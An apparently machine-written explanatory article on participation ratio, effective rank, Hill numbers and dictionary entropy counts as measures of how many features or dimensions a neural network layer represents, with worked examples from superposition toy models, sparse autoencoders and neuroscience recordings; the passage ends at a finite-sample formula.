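# Participation ratio, effective rank and entropy counts of the features a neural network represents

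## Features, dimensions and what there is to count

The participation ratio, the effective rank and the dictionary entropy count are formulas that each give a single number for how many things a layer of a neural network represents. The number of neurons is a poor guide to how many things the layer represents. A layer of 500 neurons that mostly rise and fall together carries far fewer than 500 separate signals, while another layer of the same size may respond to thousands of distinct properties of its input in overlapping patterns. Neuroscientists used the participation ratio to describe recorded brain activity, signal-processing researchers defined the effective rank, and the entropy count came from recent attempts to break a network's activity into interpretable parts. The three often disagree on the same activity, mainly because they count different things.

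### Activations as a matrix

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output coordinate of the layer is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A layer of width N has N neurons, so it turns each input into a vector of N activations, which is a point in an N-dimensional activation space.

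The activation matrix contains a network's activation vectors for many inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Here is an example with four inputs and two neurons.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | After subtracting each neuron's mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | (2, 2) |
| B | 1 | 1 | (−2, −2) |
| C | 4 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| D | 2 | 4 | (−1, 1) |

Both neurons average 3, and the last column shows their deviations from that average. The variance of each neuron is the mean of its squared deviations, (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The covariance of the pair is the mean product of their deviations, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5, which is positive because the neurons tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix therefore has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in both off-diagonal entries.

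Variance can also be measured along directions that combine neurons. The four centred points have a variance of 4 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the most of any direction, and 1 along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2, the least. These two are the principal directions, or eigenvectors, of the covariance matrix. Multiplying (1, 1) by the matrix gives (4, 4), and multiplying (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. In general, as *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) explains, each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its principal direction. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the neurons (4 + 1 = 2.5 + 2.5), so each accounts for a share of that total, here 80% and 20%. The full list of eigenvalues is called the covariance spectrum.

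Singular values describe the same cloud of points in different units. A matrix maps the circle of unit vectors to an ellipse, and *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) introduces the singular values as the half-lengths of that ellipse's axes. The centred activation matrix maps a unit direction to the vector of four projections onto it. That vector has length 4 for the diagonal direction and 2 for the direction perpendicular to it, so the singular values are 4 and 2. Squaring them and dividing by the number of inputs gives the eigenvalues again, 16/4 and 4/4. Some texts, such as *Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI* (2025), divide by one less than the number of inputs, which rescales every eigenvalue equally and does not change their shares.

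Squaring changes each value's share of the total. The singular values are 67% and 33% of their sum, while the eigenvalues are 80% and 20% of theirs, so the same formula gives different results for the two lists. Centring also affects the singular values. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) subtracts the mean first, but not everyone who computes singular values does so. For the raw, uncentred activations above, they are about 9.38 and 2, because the first also includes the distance of the whole cloud from zero.

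The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and it can never exceed N. The example has rank 2. Inputs A and B alone would give rank 1, since both points lie on the diagonal. Rank is a crude measure because moving B off the diagonal by a thousandth would raise this rank from 1 to 2, although the activity would barely change. Effective counts take the size of each singular value into account.

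### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a sentence being in French. A more precise definition has been hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, seemed too broad, since "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture. The second, a property that humans understand, would exclude whatever a network discovers before we do. They tentatively preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

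The working assumption about how a network stores features is more definite. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The strengths f may depend on the input in complicated ways; only the step from strengths to activations is linear. The best-known evidence for this linearity comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The assumption that features are directions does not hold everywhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites quantities that language models store along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions. Computing a covariance spectrum does not require this assumption, but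 interpreting the spectrum as a statement about features does. The entropy count requires it even for the computation, because a sparse dictionary consists of directions.

### More features than dimensions

Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, which makes their inner product zero. If all the feature directions are orthogonal, the inner product of the activation vector with one feature's direction measures that feature alone. An N-dimensional space has room for only N such directions. With more than N features, some directions must overlap, and the inner product for one feature then includes small contributions from others, which is called interference. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition.

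A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features stored along the axes of a two-neuron layer. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal and the features don't interfere with each other.

How much features must overlap depends on how many there are. For n unit vectors in N dimensions, with n greater than N, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors sum to at least n(n − N)/N. In high dimensions, this total can be spread over many pairs so that each overlap is small. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that for any fixed tolerance, the number of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products stay within it can grow exponentially with the dimension.

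A purely linear network does best to avoid even small interference between features. In the linear toy model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, representing more features than the N that fit orthogonally never helps, and the model keeps the N most important ones, much as principal component analysis would. Interference does less harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs, and a ReLU follows the read-out. If a single feature is active, its interference with the others appears as small numbers where there should be zeros. The ReLU removes the negative ones without adding error, and a slightly negative bias pushes the small positive ones below zero so that they are removed too. Harmful interference then comes mostly from inputs on which several features are active together, which sparsity makes rare.

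Elhage and colleagues saw this happen in training. They gave a two-neuron model five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

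Sparsity also resolves ambiguities that no choice of decoder could. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by representing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120° apart. A dark red (one third red, nothing else) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) land on the same point, because equal amounts of the three colours cancel. If at most two of the three can be present at a time, salmon is excluded and every point in the plane represents only one colour.

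### The pentagon

In an idealised version of that five-feature model, the layer has two neurons and the features have unit directions 72° apart. Each input activates only one feature, always at strength 1, and all five features occur equally often. The activation matrix therefore has only five distinct rows.

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.951 |
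| 3 | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.951 |

Both columns sum to zero, so the data are centred. Neighbouring directions have inner product cos 72° ≈ 0.309, and non-neighbouring directions have cos 144° ≈ −0.809. The squared inner products over all ordered pairs of distinct directions sum to 7.5, the minimum the bound allows for five directions in a plane.

When feature 1 is active, the inner products with the five directions are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Multiplying them by 1.447, subtracting 0.447 and applying a ReLU gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The same rule works for each of the other features.

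The rule depends on only one feature being active at a time. When two neighbours are active together, as Levine points out, projecting onto either one returns 1.31 instead of 1. The error is worse when the two active features are not neighbours. Features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation vector as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618, so the rule reports some of feature 2 and misses both features that are active. Two features could be active at once if the plane held three directions, but not with five. In general, packing more features into the same width requires that fewer be active at once.

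### Sparse autoencoders

In the pentagon the directions are given. In a trained network nobody knows them, and researchers have to estimate them from the activation matrix. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, who proposed the dictionary entropy count, use the plain version. An encoder computes

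z = ReLU(Wx + b)

where z has D entries, and D is larger than N. Each entry is the activation of one latent, the name for an element of the dictionary. The decoder gives every latent a direction d and rebuilds the activation vector as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum small, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|)

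The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets how heavily it weighs.

Without a penalty the problem would have no unique answer, because a dictionary wider than the layer can express the same vector in infinitely many ways. The vector for feature 1 in the pentagon can be written as direction 1 with coefficient 1, or as directions 2 and 5 with coefficients of 1.618 each. The penalty is 1 for the first and 3.236 for the second. This only works if the directions have a fixed length. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, normalise theirs because otherwise the autoencoder could double a direction, halve its activation and rebuild x equally well with half the penalty. Any count that adds up latent activations also depends on how the directions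 are scaled.

The read-out rule for the pentagon is an encoder of this form. Its weights are 1.447 times the feature directions, and its bias is −0.447. With the five directions as the decoder, it reconstructs every row of the matrix exactly, using one active latent per row.

Real dictionaries are much larger, and the experimenter chooses their size. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed one 512-neuron layer with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied a run with 4,096 most closely. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, aiming for 80 or 160 active latents at a time. It used a common variation that penalises the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations.

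A latent is therefore not necessarily a feature of the network. Shi and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature into several latents. Levine raises the broader concern that the dictionary may be a convenient coordinate system for describing the activations that matches nothing in the network's computation.

### Three questions in one

The number of features a layer represents can mean at least three things. It can mean the number of dimensions the activity fills, which depends on how the variance spreads over the principal directions and requires no notion of a feature. It can mean the number of dictionary elements the activation is spread across, which requires a trained dictionary and varies from one dictionary to another. It can also mean the number of feature values a decoder could recover from the activation vector, which requires a list of true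 features, a class of decoders and an error tolerance.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows that the three counts can differ. A single neuron stores two features in opposite directions, so that its activation is f₁ − f₂, and each feature is independently present with probability p. The activity fills one dimension. A dictionary with one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative divides the activation between two elements. The number of readable features depends on the decoder. A ReLU decoder fails only when both features are present, so it misses a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 5% when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder misses half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become. If a feature counts as readable only when the decoder recovers most of its variance, the neuron holds two readable features for the ReLU decoder and none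 for the linear one.

The participation ratio and the effective rank address the question about dimensions, as Bereska and colleagues note when they distinguish their own measure from both. The dictionary entropy count addresses the question about shared activation. None of these three measures tests whether a feature can be read back, which is a condition in Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition.

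The same formula can be applied to any list of non-negative numbers, and what it measures depends on the list. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies a participation ratio to the lengths of the feature vectors in a toy model and treats the result as the number of features represented. This is possible because the feature vectors in a toy model can be inspected directly. For a trained network, the available lists are the covariance spectrum, the singular values and the activations of whatever dictionary someone has trained.

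## Effective numbers: the formula the counts share

Whichever of these lists supplies the numbers, the first step towards a count is to divide every entry by the total, so that the entries become shares p₁, p₂, …, pₙ adding up to 1. If the n shares are equal, the count should be n. If they are unequal, it should come out lower, because some items hardly matter. An effective number is the number of equally weighted items that would be as diverse as the uneven list. "As diverse" can mean several things, and a parameter q, called the order, selects one of them:

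D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The sum includes only the non-zero shares. Ecologists call D_q the Hill number of order q. Four orders matter most, and each gives a different value for the shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

| Order q | What the formula becomes | Value for (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | the number of non-zero shares | 4 |
| 1 | the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 3.36 |
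| 2 | one over the sum of squared shares, 1/Σ pᵢ² | 2.91 |
| ∞ | one over the largest share | 2 |

The order-2 count is the average number of pairs someone must draw to get a match, if they draw items at random with the shares as probabilities and replace the first item before drawing the second. A pair matches with probability Σ pᵢ², which here is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156 + 0.0156 ≈ 0.344, so a match takes 2.91 pairs on average.

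Order 1 needs a limit, because the exponent 1/(1 − q) is undefined at q = 1. Taking logarithms gives

ln D_q = ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q)

At q = 1 the shares sum to 1, so the numerator and denominator of ln D_q = ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q) are both zero. L'Hôpital's rule replaces each with its derivative with respect to q. The numerator's derivative is Σ pᵢ^q ln pᵢ divided by Σ pᵢ^q, which equals Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ at q = 1, and the denominator's derivative is −1. So ln D₁ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is the Shannon entropy. Bits are easiest when the shares are powers of a half. For shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, so D₁ = 2^1.75 ≈ 3.36.

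For very large q, the terms with the largest share, p_max, dominate the sum. If m items have this share, the sum is close to m·p_max^q, so ln D_q approaches (ln m + q ln p_max)/(1 − q). This tends to −ln p_max, which gives the last row of the table.

### Why the value never rises with q

The values in the table fall from top to bottom, as they do for any uneven list. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book by the mathematician Tom Leinster, explains why by presenting the formula as an average of rarities. The rarity of item i is 1/pᵢ, so the four rarities in the example are 2, 4, 8 and 8. D_q is their average, weighted by the items' shares, and q determines the type of average. Order 0 gives the arithmetic mean, 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.125 × 8 + 0.125 × 8 = 4. Order 1 gives the geometric mean, order 2 the harmonic mean, and infinite order the smallest rarity. An arithmetic mean is never below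 the geometric mean of the same numbers, which is never below their harmonic mean.

The general case uses the power mean (Σ pᵢrᵢ^t)^(1/t) of the rarities rᵢ, with exponent t = 1 − q. For two exponents 0 < s < t, the function y^(t/s) is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives Σ pᵢrᵢ^t ≥ (Σ pᵢrᵢ^s)^(t/s). Taking the t-th root of both sides shows that the larger exponent, which corresponds to the lower order q, gives the larger mean. When s < t < 0, the function is concave, which reverses the inequality, but taking the t-th root reverses it again because t is negative. D_q is continuous at q = 1, where the two ranges meet, so the ordering holds across both ranges. Equality holds only when all the non-zero shares are equal.

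Higher orders give less weight to rare items because raising shares to a power shrinks small ones proportionally more than large ones. In the example, the smallest items contribute as much to the sum as the largest at q = 0, a sixteenth as much at q = 2 and about a thousandth as much at q = 5. The book's most extreme illustration is the great apes, which comprise eight species, although humans make up 99.99% of the individuals. The order-0 value is 8, while the order-1 value is about 1.001.

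### What makes it a number

Entropy and D_q both measure diversity, but two properties make D_q a count. First, n equal shares give n at every order, since the sum is n(1/n)^q = n^(1 − q), and raising that to the power 1/(1 − q) leaves n. Second, pooling two collections with the same D_q doubles the value, even if their shares differ, provided that the collections have no items in common and get equal weight. Pooling halves every share, so if each collection had the sum S, the pooled sum is 2 × S/2^q = 2^(1 − q)S, and the final exponent turns the factor 2^(1 − q) into 2. For instance, pooling two disjoint copies of the example gives an order-2 value of 5.82, twice 2.91.

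In *Entropy and diversity*, the ecologist Lou Jost (2006) showed what goes wrong without these properties. He imagined one bird community in Costa Rica and another in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and none in common. Each community should hold half of the pooled diversity. The ratio of one community's effective number to that of the pool is 0.5 at every order. The same ratio is 0.85 for Shannon entropy and 0.99 for the Gini–Simpson index (one minus the sum of squared shares), which would suggest that the communities are almost the same. Real data show the same problem. Butterflies in the canopy and the understory of a South American rainforest belong to largely different species, yet the Gini–Simpson ratio is 0.95. After conversion to effective numbers, it is 0.59.

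In machine learning, *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) also argues for effective numbers because they can be compared as ratios and percentages. The number of effective items falls from about 90 to 60 when entropy drops from 4.5 to 4.1, a change that looks minor on the entropy scale.

A drawback of the doubling property is that splitting items can double the count even when nothing else has changed. In the version that Jost credits to the ecologist Mark Hill, the males and females of every species are counted as separate species. Replacing each latent in a dictionary with two equally active copies would likewise double a count of latents. This happens because the formula treats all items as entirely distinct. Variants such as the Vendi Score allow for similarity between items.

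### From ecology to physics and language models

Alfréd Rényi introduced a family of entropies with an adjustable order in 1961. In 1973, Hill proposed their exponentials, now called Hill numbers, as measures of biological diversity. Ecologists had used the phrase "effective number of species" since the 1960s. Economists call the same quantity a "numbers equivalent" and use its reciprocal to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. According to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024), Leinster proved that the Hill numbers are the only measures that both treat species as completely dissimilar and satisfy a standard list of requirements for diversity.

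Physicists came to the order-2 formula by asking how many atoms take part in a vibration. Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, computed the vibrations of a glass and found them generally less spread out than the wave-like vibrations of a perfect crystal. To measure this spread, physicists square each atom's amplitude and scale the squares to add up to 1, which gives the shares. The sum of the squared shares is called the inverse participation ratio. It is near 1 when a few atoms do most of the moving and near 1/N when all N move equally (*Phonon density of states of silica (SiO2) nanopore via molecular dynamics simulations*, 2025). Quantum physicists use the same sum to describe how far a wave function spreads.

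Physicists usually define the participation ratio as the effective number divided by the number of atoms. In *Anomalous vibrational properties in the continuum limit of glasses* (2017), for instance, it is 1/N when only one of N particles moves and 1 when all vibrate equally. Four atoms with the shares in the example would have an effective number of 2.91 and a participation ratio of 0.73. Terms vary even within physics, and *Localization-delocalization transition for disordered cubic harmonic lattices* (2012) calls this fraction the participation number. Neuroscientists kept the name "participation ratio" but use it for the effective number itself.

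Perplexity, a standard score for language models, is closely related to the order-1 value. It is the exponential of the average surprise, where the surprise at a word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gives four possible next words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the words occur at those rates, the perplexity is 3.36, equivalent to a choice among 3.36 equally likely words. If all four occur equally often, the average surprise is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits and the perplexity is 2^2.25 = 4.76. Perplexity can therefore exceed the number of options when the model's probabilities are wrong, which can't happen with an effective number because it uses only one set of shares.

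### Two choices define each count

The counts covered here differ only in the list of numbers that supplies the shares and in the order q. The last column of the table gives each count's value for the earlier example of four inputs and two neurons, whose covariance eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and whose centred singular values are 4 and 2.

| Count | List that supplies the shares | Order q | Value in the two-neuron example |
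| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | singular values | 0 | 2 |
| Singular-value effective rank | singular values | 1 | 1.89 |
| Eigenvalue effective rank | covariance eigenvalues | 1 | 1.65 |
| Participation ratio | covariance eigenvalues | 2 | 1.47 |
| Dictionary entropy count (F) | activation masses | 1 | depends on the dictionary |

The two effective ranks apply the same order to different lists of shares. The participation ratio is computed from the same list as the eigenvalue effective rank, so only the order differs. F uses the shares of latents rather than of directions of variance. Each share is the latent's activation mass, which Bereska and colleagues define as its fraction of the total absolute activation of all latents over a dataset.

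Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, also includes the infinite-order count of eigenvalues, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. Del Giudice advises against using it because it doesn't depend on how the remaining variance is distributed. In three example spectra for four variables, the largest eigenvalue accounts for half of the variance, so the count is 2 whether the other half lies along one, two or three further directions.

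Choosing the list also means deciding whether and how to process the data before computing the eigenvalues. Del Giudice discusses rescaling every variable to unit variance first, which replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix. For two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 100 and 1, the participation ratio is 101²/(100² + 1²) ≈ 1.02 from the covariance matrix and exactly 2 from the correlation matrix. Whether a low-variance neuron should count as much as a high-variance one depends on what the count is for.

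### Richness and evenness

Ecologists distinguish richness, the number of species present, from evenness, how equal their shares are. Order 0 measures richness alone. A count of order 1 or 2 mixes the two, so very different lists can give the same value. For example, one list has two items with shares of 0.5 each, and another has ten items, one with a share of 0.7 and nine with 1/30 each. The squared shares sum to 0.5 in both lists (0.25 + 0.25 in the first, 0.49 + 9/900 in the second), so both have an order-2 value of 2.

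| Order q | Two equal items | One large item and nine small ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ∞ | 2 | 1.43 |

An order-2 value limits the size of the largest share, p_max. The sum of squares is at least p_max² and at most p_max, so if the order-2 value is 2, the largest share is between 0.5 and 0.71. The largest shares in the two lists are at or near opposite ends of that range.

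This ambiguity mattered in a dispute about language models. An earlier paper had reported that when models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, collected 750 such answers from 15 models and labelled what each one compared time to. Rivers accounted for 85.1% of the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, and no other metaphor was nearly as common. The order-1 effective number for those answers was still 1.86, which could be mistaken for confirmation of the two clusters.

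Dividing an effective number by the number of items gives a simple measure of evenness. At order 2, physicists call this measure the participation ratio. It is 1 for the two equal items and 0.2 for the ten unequal ones. The measure works badly when many items are negligible, because each still adds one to the divisor. Leinster instead recommends plotting D_q against q, a graph called a diversity profile. A flat profile means equal shares, and a steep initial drop means many rare items.

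Profiles can cross, and then which list is more diverse depends on the order. Newman and Peres-Neto illustrate this with a conservation biologist who can protect only one of two communities. One has more species and the other is more even, and the one with more species looks more diverse only at low orders. Such crossings are common. *Entropy and Diversity* discusses data from 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, where the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs.

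The same can happen with two layers of a network. Suppose one layer has two equal covariance eigenvalues, while another has one eigenvalue holding 75% of the variance and nine sharing the rest equally. The participation ratio is 2 for the first layer and 1.76 for the second. The eigenvalue effective rank is 2 for the first and 3.04 for the second, which reverses their order.

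## The participation ratio: how many dimensions neural activity fills

If the covariance matrix C of a layer's activations has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N, the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio by the squared sum of the eigenvalues gives one over the sum of each eigenvalue's squared share of the total, which is the order-2 effective number. If D eigenvalues equal c and one more has a tiny value ε, the rank is D + 1, but the participation ratio is only about D + 2ε/c, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

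Some neuroscience theorists, like the physicists, divide the participation ratio by the number of neurons. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) does this, so a value of 0.05 in a network of 1,000 neurons means 50 dimensions.

### A formula without eigenvalues

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then multiplying v by C twice gives λ²v, so the eigenvalues of C² are the squares of those of C. Therefore

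PR = tr(C)² / tr(C²)

Because C is symmetric, tr(C²) is the sum of the squares of all its entries. In the earlier example of two neurons, the diagonal entries are 2.5 and the off-diagonal entries are 1.5. The squared trace is 5² = 25 and the squared entries sum to 6.25 + 6.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 17, so the participation ratio is 25/17 ≈ 1.47, the same value that the eigenvalues 4 and 1 give.

Covariances between neurons appear only in the denominator, so at fixed variances any correlation lowers the count. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, worked out the case of N neurons with equal variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The trace is Nσ², and the squared entries sum to Nσ⁴ + N(N − 1)ρ²σ⁴, which gives

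PR = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²)

The participation ratio is N when ρ = 0, but for any other ρ it levels off at 1/ρ² as N grows. For ρ = 0.1, ten neurons fill 9.2 dimensions, 100 fill 50, and 1,000 fill 91, approaching a limit of 100. If the neurons instead form separate clusters, with correlations only inside each cluster, the limit is multiplied by the number of clusters.

Even very weak correlations can substantially lower the participation ratio of a large network, because the number of pairs grows as N². Ten thousand neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.01 fill only about 5,000 dimensions. Because the correlations are squared, positive and negative ones do not cancel. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025) report in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* that the main contribution in large random networks comes from the variation in covariances across pairs.

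### Between one and the rank

The eigenvalues are variances, so none is negative. Expanding the numerator, (λ₁ + … + λ_N)², gives the denominator, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, plus the cross terms 2λᵢλⱼ, which are never negative. The participation ratio is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only when all the variance lies along one direction.

The upper bound follows from the rule that an effective number never increases as its order increases. The participation ratio has order 2, and the rank, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, has order 0. The participation ratio therefore cannot exceed the rank, and it equals the rank only when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

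The rank cannot exceed the number of neurons. With P inputs, it also cannot exceed P − 1, because the centred activation vectors sum to zero and any one of them can be calculated from the others. Twenty inputs can therefore show at most 19 dimensions, even if the network's activity would fill more over a larger set of inputs.

### From atoms to neurons

Physicists had used the formula to count the atoms that take part in a vibration. Neuroscientists apply it to the variances of neural activity along its principal directions, so it measures how many dimensions the activity fills. A vibration that moves all atoms equally has the highest possible participation ratio, but neural activity in which all neurons rise and fall together has the lowest, because it varies along only one direction.

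Clark and colleagues cite *Inferring stimulus selectivity from the spatial structure of neural network dynamics* (Kanaka Rajan, Larry Abbott and Haim Sompolinsky, 2010) as an early use of the participation ratio. The paper compared the activity patterns that a model network generates on its own with those that an input evokes. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (2017), Peiran Gao, Surya Ganguli and colleagues asked why recordings of hundreds of neurons so often fill only a few dimensions and whether recording more neurons would change that. One possible reason is that laboratory tasks are simple. Clark and colleagues note that activity tends to fill more dimensions when an animal has a complicated task or no task.

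Mazzucato and colleagues compared spontaneous and evoked activity in rats. They implanted bundles of sixteen fine wires in the taste area of the cortex and delivered salt, sugar, citric acid or quinine into the mouth. This gave them 27 groups of three to nine simultaneously recorded neurons. For each group, they compared the five seconds after a taste arrived with five seconds of ongoing activity between trials. They used a statistical model to divide the recordings into stretches of steady firing and took one vector of firing rates from each stretch.

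| | Mean participation ratio | Range | Increase per additional neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ongoing activity | 2.6 | 1.2 to 5.0 | 0.26 |
| After a taste | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.13 |

These raw figures are not directly comparable, because the ongoing estimates used 73 to 129 trials and the evoked ones only 7 to 11 per taste, and fewer trials lower the estimate. When Mazzucato and colleagues matched the number and length of trials, activity after a taste still filled significantly fewer dimensions. The drop was largest in the first second. With firing rates measured in 200-millisecond bins, each additional neuron added about 0.57 dimensions before the taste, 0.07 in the first second after it and 0.38 from then on. The researchers concluded that a stimulus briefly makes the activity more stereotyped.

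The difference in slope between the two conditions is more trustworthy than the slope values. Slopes were about twice as steep with fixed bins as with stretches of steady firing, but ongoing activity had the steeper slope at every bin width from 10 milliseconds to 5 seconds. Groups of at most nine neurons are too small to show where the growth levels off, so Mazzucato and colleagues relied on the formula for correlated neurons and a simulated network to estimate that.

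### Directions, not neurons or features

The participation ratio counts directions in activation space, each weighted by its variance. Rotating all the activation vectors together leaves the ratio unchanged, even though it changes how every neuron responds. The ratio also does not count features. In the pentagon example, the variance is 0.5 in every direction of the plane, so the participation ratio is exactly 2 although the layer represents five features. Even without superposition, the ratio is lower than the number of features when one feature has much more variance than the others.

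Multiplying all activations by the same constant also leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so the ratio doesn't measure how far apart the points are. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this when they converted language models' metaphors about twelve topics into vectors. The metaphors about time had the third-smallest total variance but the highest participation ratio. Most of them compared time to a river, and the small differences among those answers pointed in many directions.

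Clouds of different shapes can also have the same participation ratio. Points spread evenly around a circle have a ratio of 2, although a single angle locates each one. A filled disc also has a ratio of 2, and so do two equally long lines that cross at right angles. Mazzucato and colleagues give a neural example of the crossed lines, in which one stimulus drives one neuron and a second stimulus drives another.

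Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, compared dimension estimates based on the covariance spectrum with the dimension of the attractor, the set of states on which a network's activity settles. In their simulated networks, each neuron's firing rate is a fixed S-shaped function of its total input, so the inputs and the rates contain the same information, but the covariance-based estimates for inputs and rates differed strongly. As the connections became very strong, both estimates levelled off, while the attractor dimension peaked at less than a tenth of the number of neurons and then declined slightly. In general, a covariance-based estimate can be higher or lower than the attractor dimension.

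### How much variance the leading directions explain

When the participation ratio is k, the k largest principal components typically explain most of the variance, but not all of it. Chun and colleagues give the share as 70 to 80 per cent, a rule of thumb from Gao and colleagues. In the rat recordings it was 80 to 90 per cent.

The rule's accuracy depends on the spectrum. If each eigenvalue is half the previous one, the shares of variance are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their squares sum to 1/3. The participation ratio is therefore 3, and the first three directions explain 87.5 per cent of the variance. If all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, the participation ratio equals their number, and those directions explain all of the variance. The fraction explained can also be much lower. Suppose one direction has half of the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally. The squared shares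 sum to 0.25 + 0.0025, which gives a participation ratio of 3.96, but the first four directions explain only 51.5 per cent of the variance. Adding up the eigenvalues directly is therefore a more reliable way to find how many directions are needed to keep a given fraction of the variance.

### Centring across inputs or across neurons

To compute the covariance matrix, we first subtract each neuron's mean across inputs from its activations. We can instead subtract each input's mean across neurons. Chun and colleagues call the first result the task dimensionality and the second the neuron dimensionality. The choice can change the participation ratio substantially, as the earlier example of four inputs and two neurons shows.

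| Centring | Resulting activation vectors | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across inputs | (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 1.47 |
| Across neurons | (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 1 |
| None | (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 2), (2, 4) | 1.09 |

With two neurons, centring across neurons removes the activity they share and leaves only the difference between them. Without centring, the cloud's distance from zero acts like very large variance along one direction and pulls the count towards 1.

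Chun and colleagues recommend centring across inputs to study how a network encodes a set of stimuli, and across neurons to study how neurons vary together. Centring across inputs is the usual choice in neuroscience and machine learning.

### Too few inputs, too few neurons

An experimenter can show an animal only some of all possible images and record only some of the neurons in a brain area. The activation matrix is then a small sample from a much larger one. The naive estimate, which applies the formula directly to the sample, is usually too low. For P inputs, Q recorded neurons and a true participation ratio γ, Chun and colleagues derive the approximate law

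average of 1/PR_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

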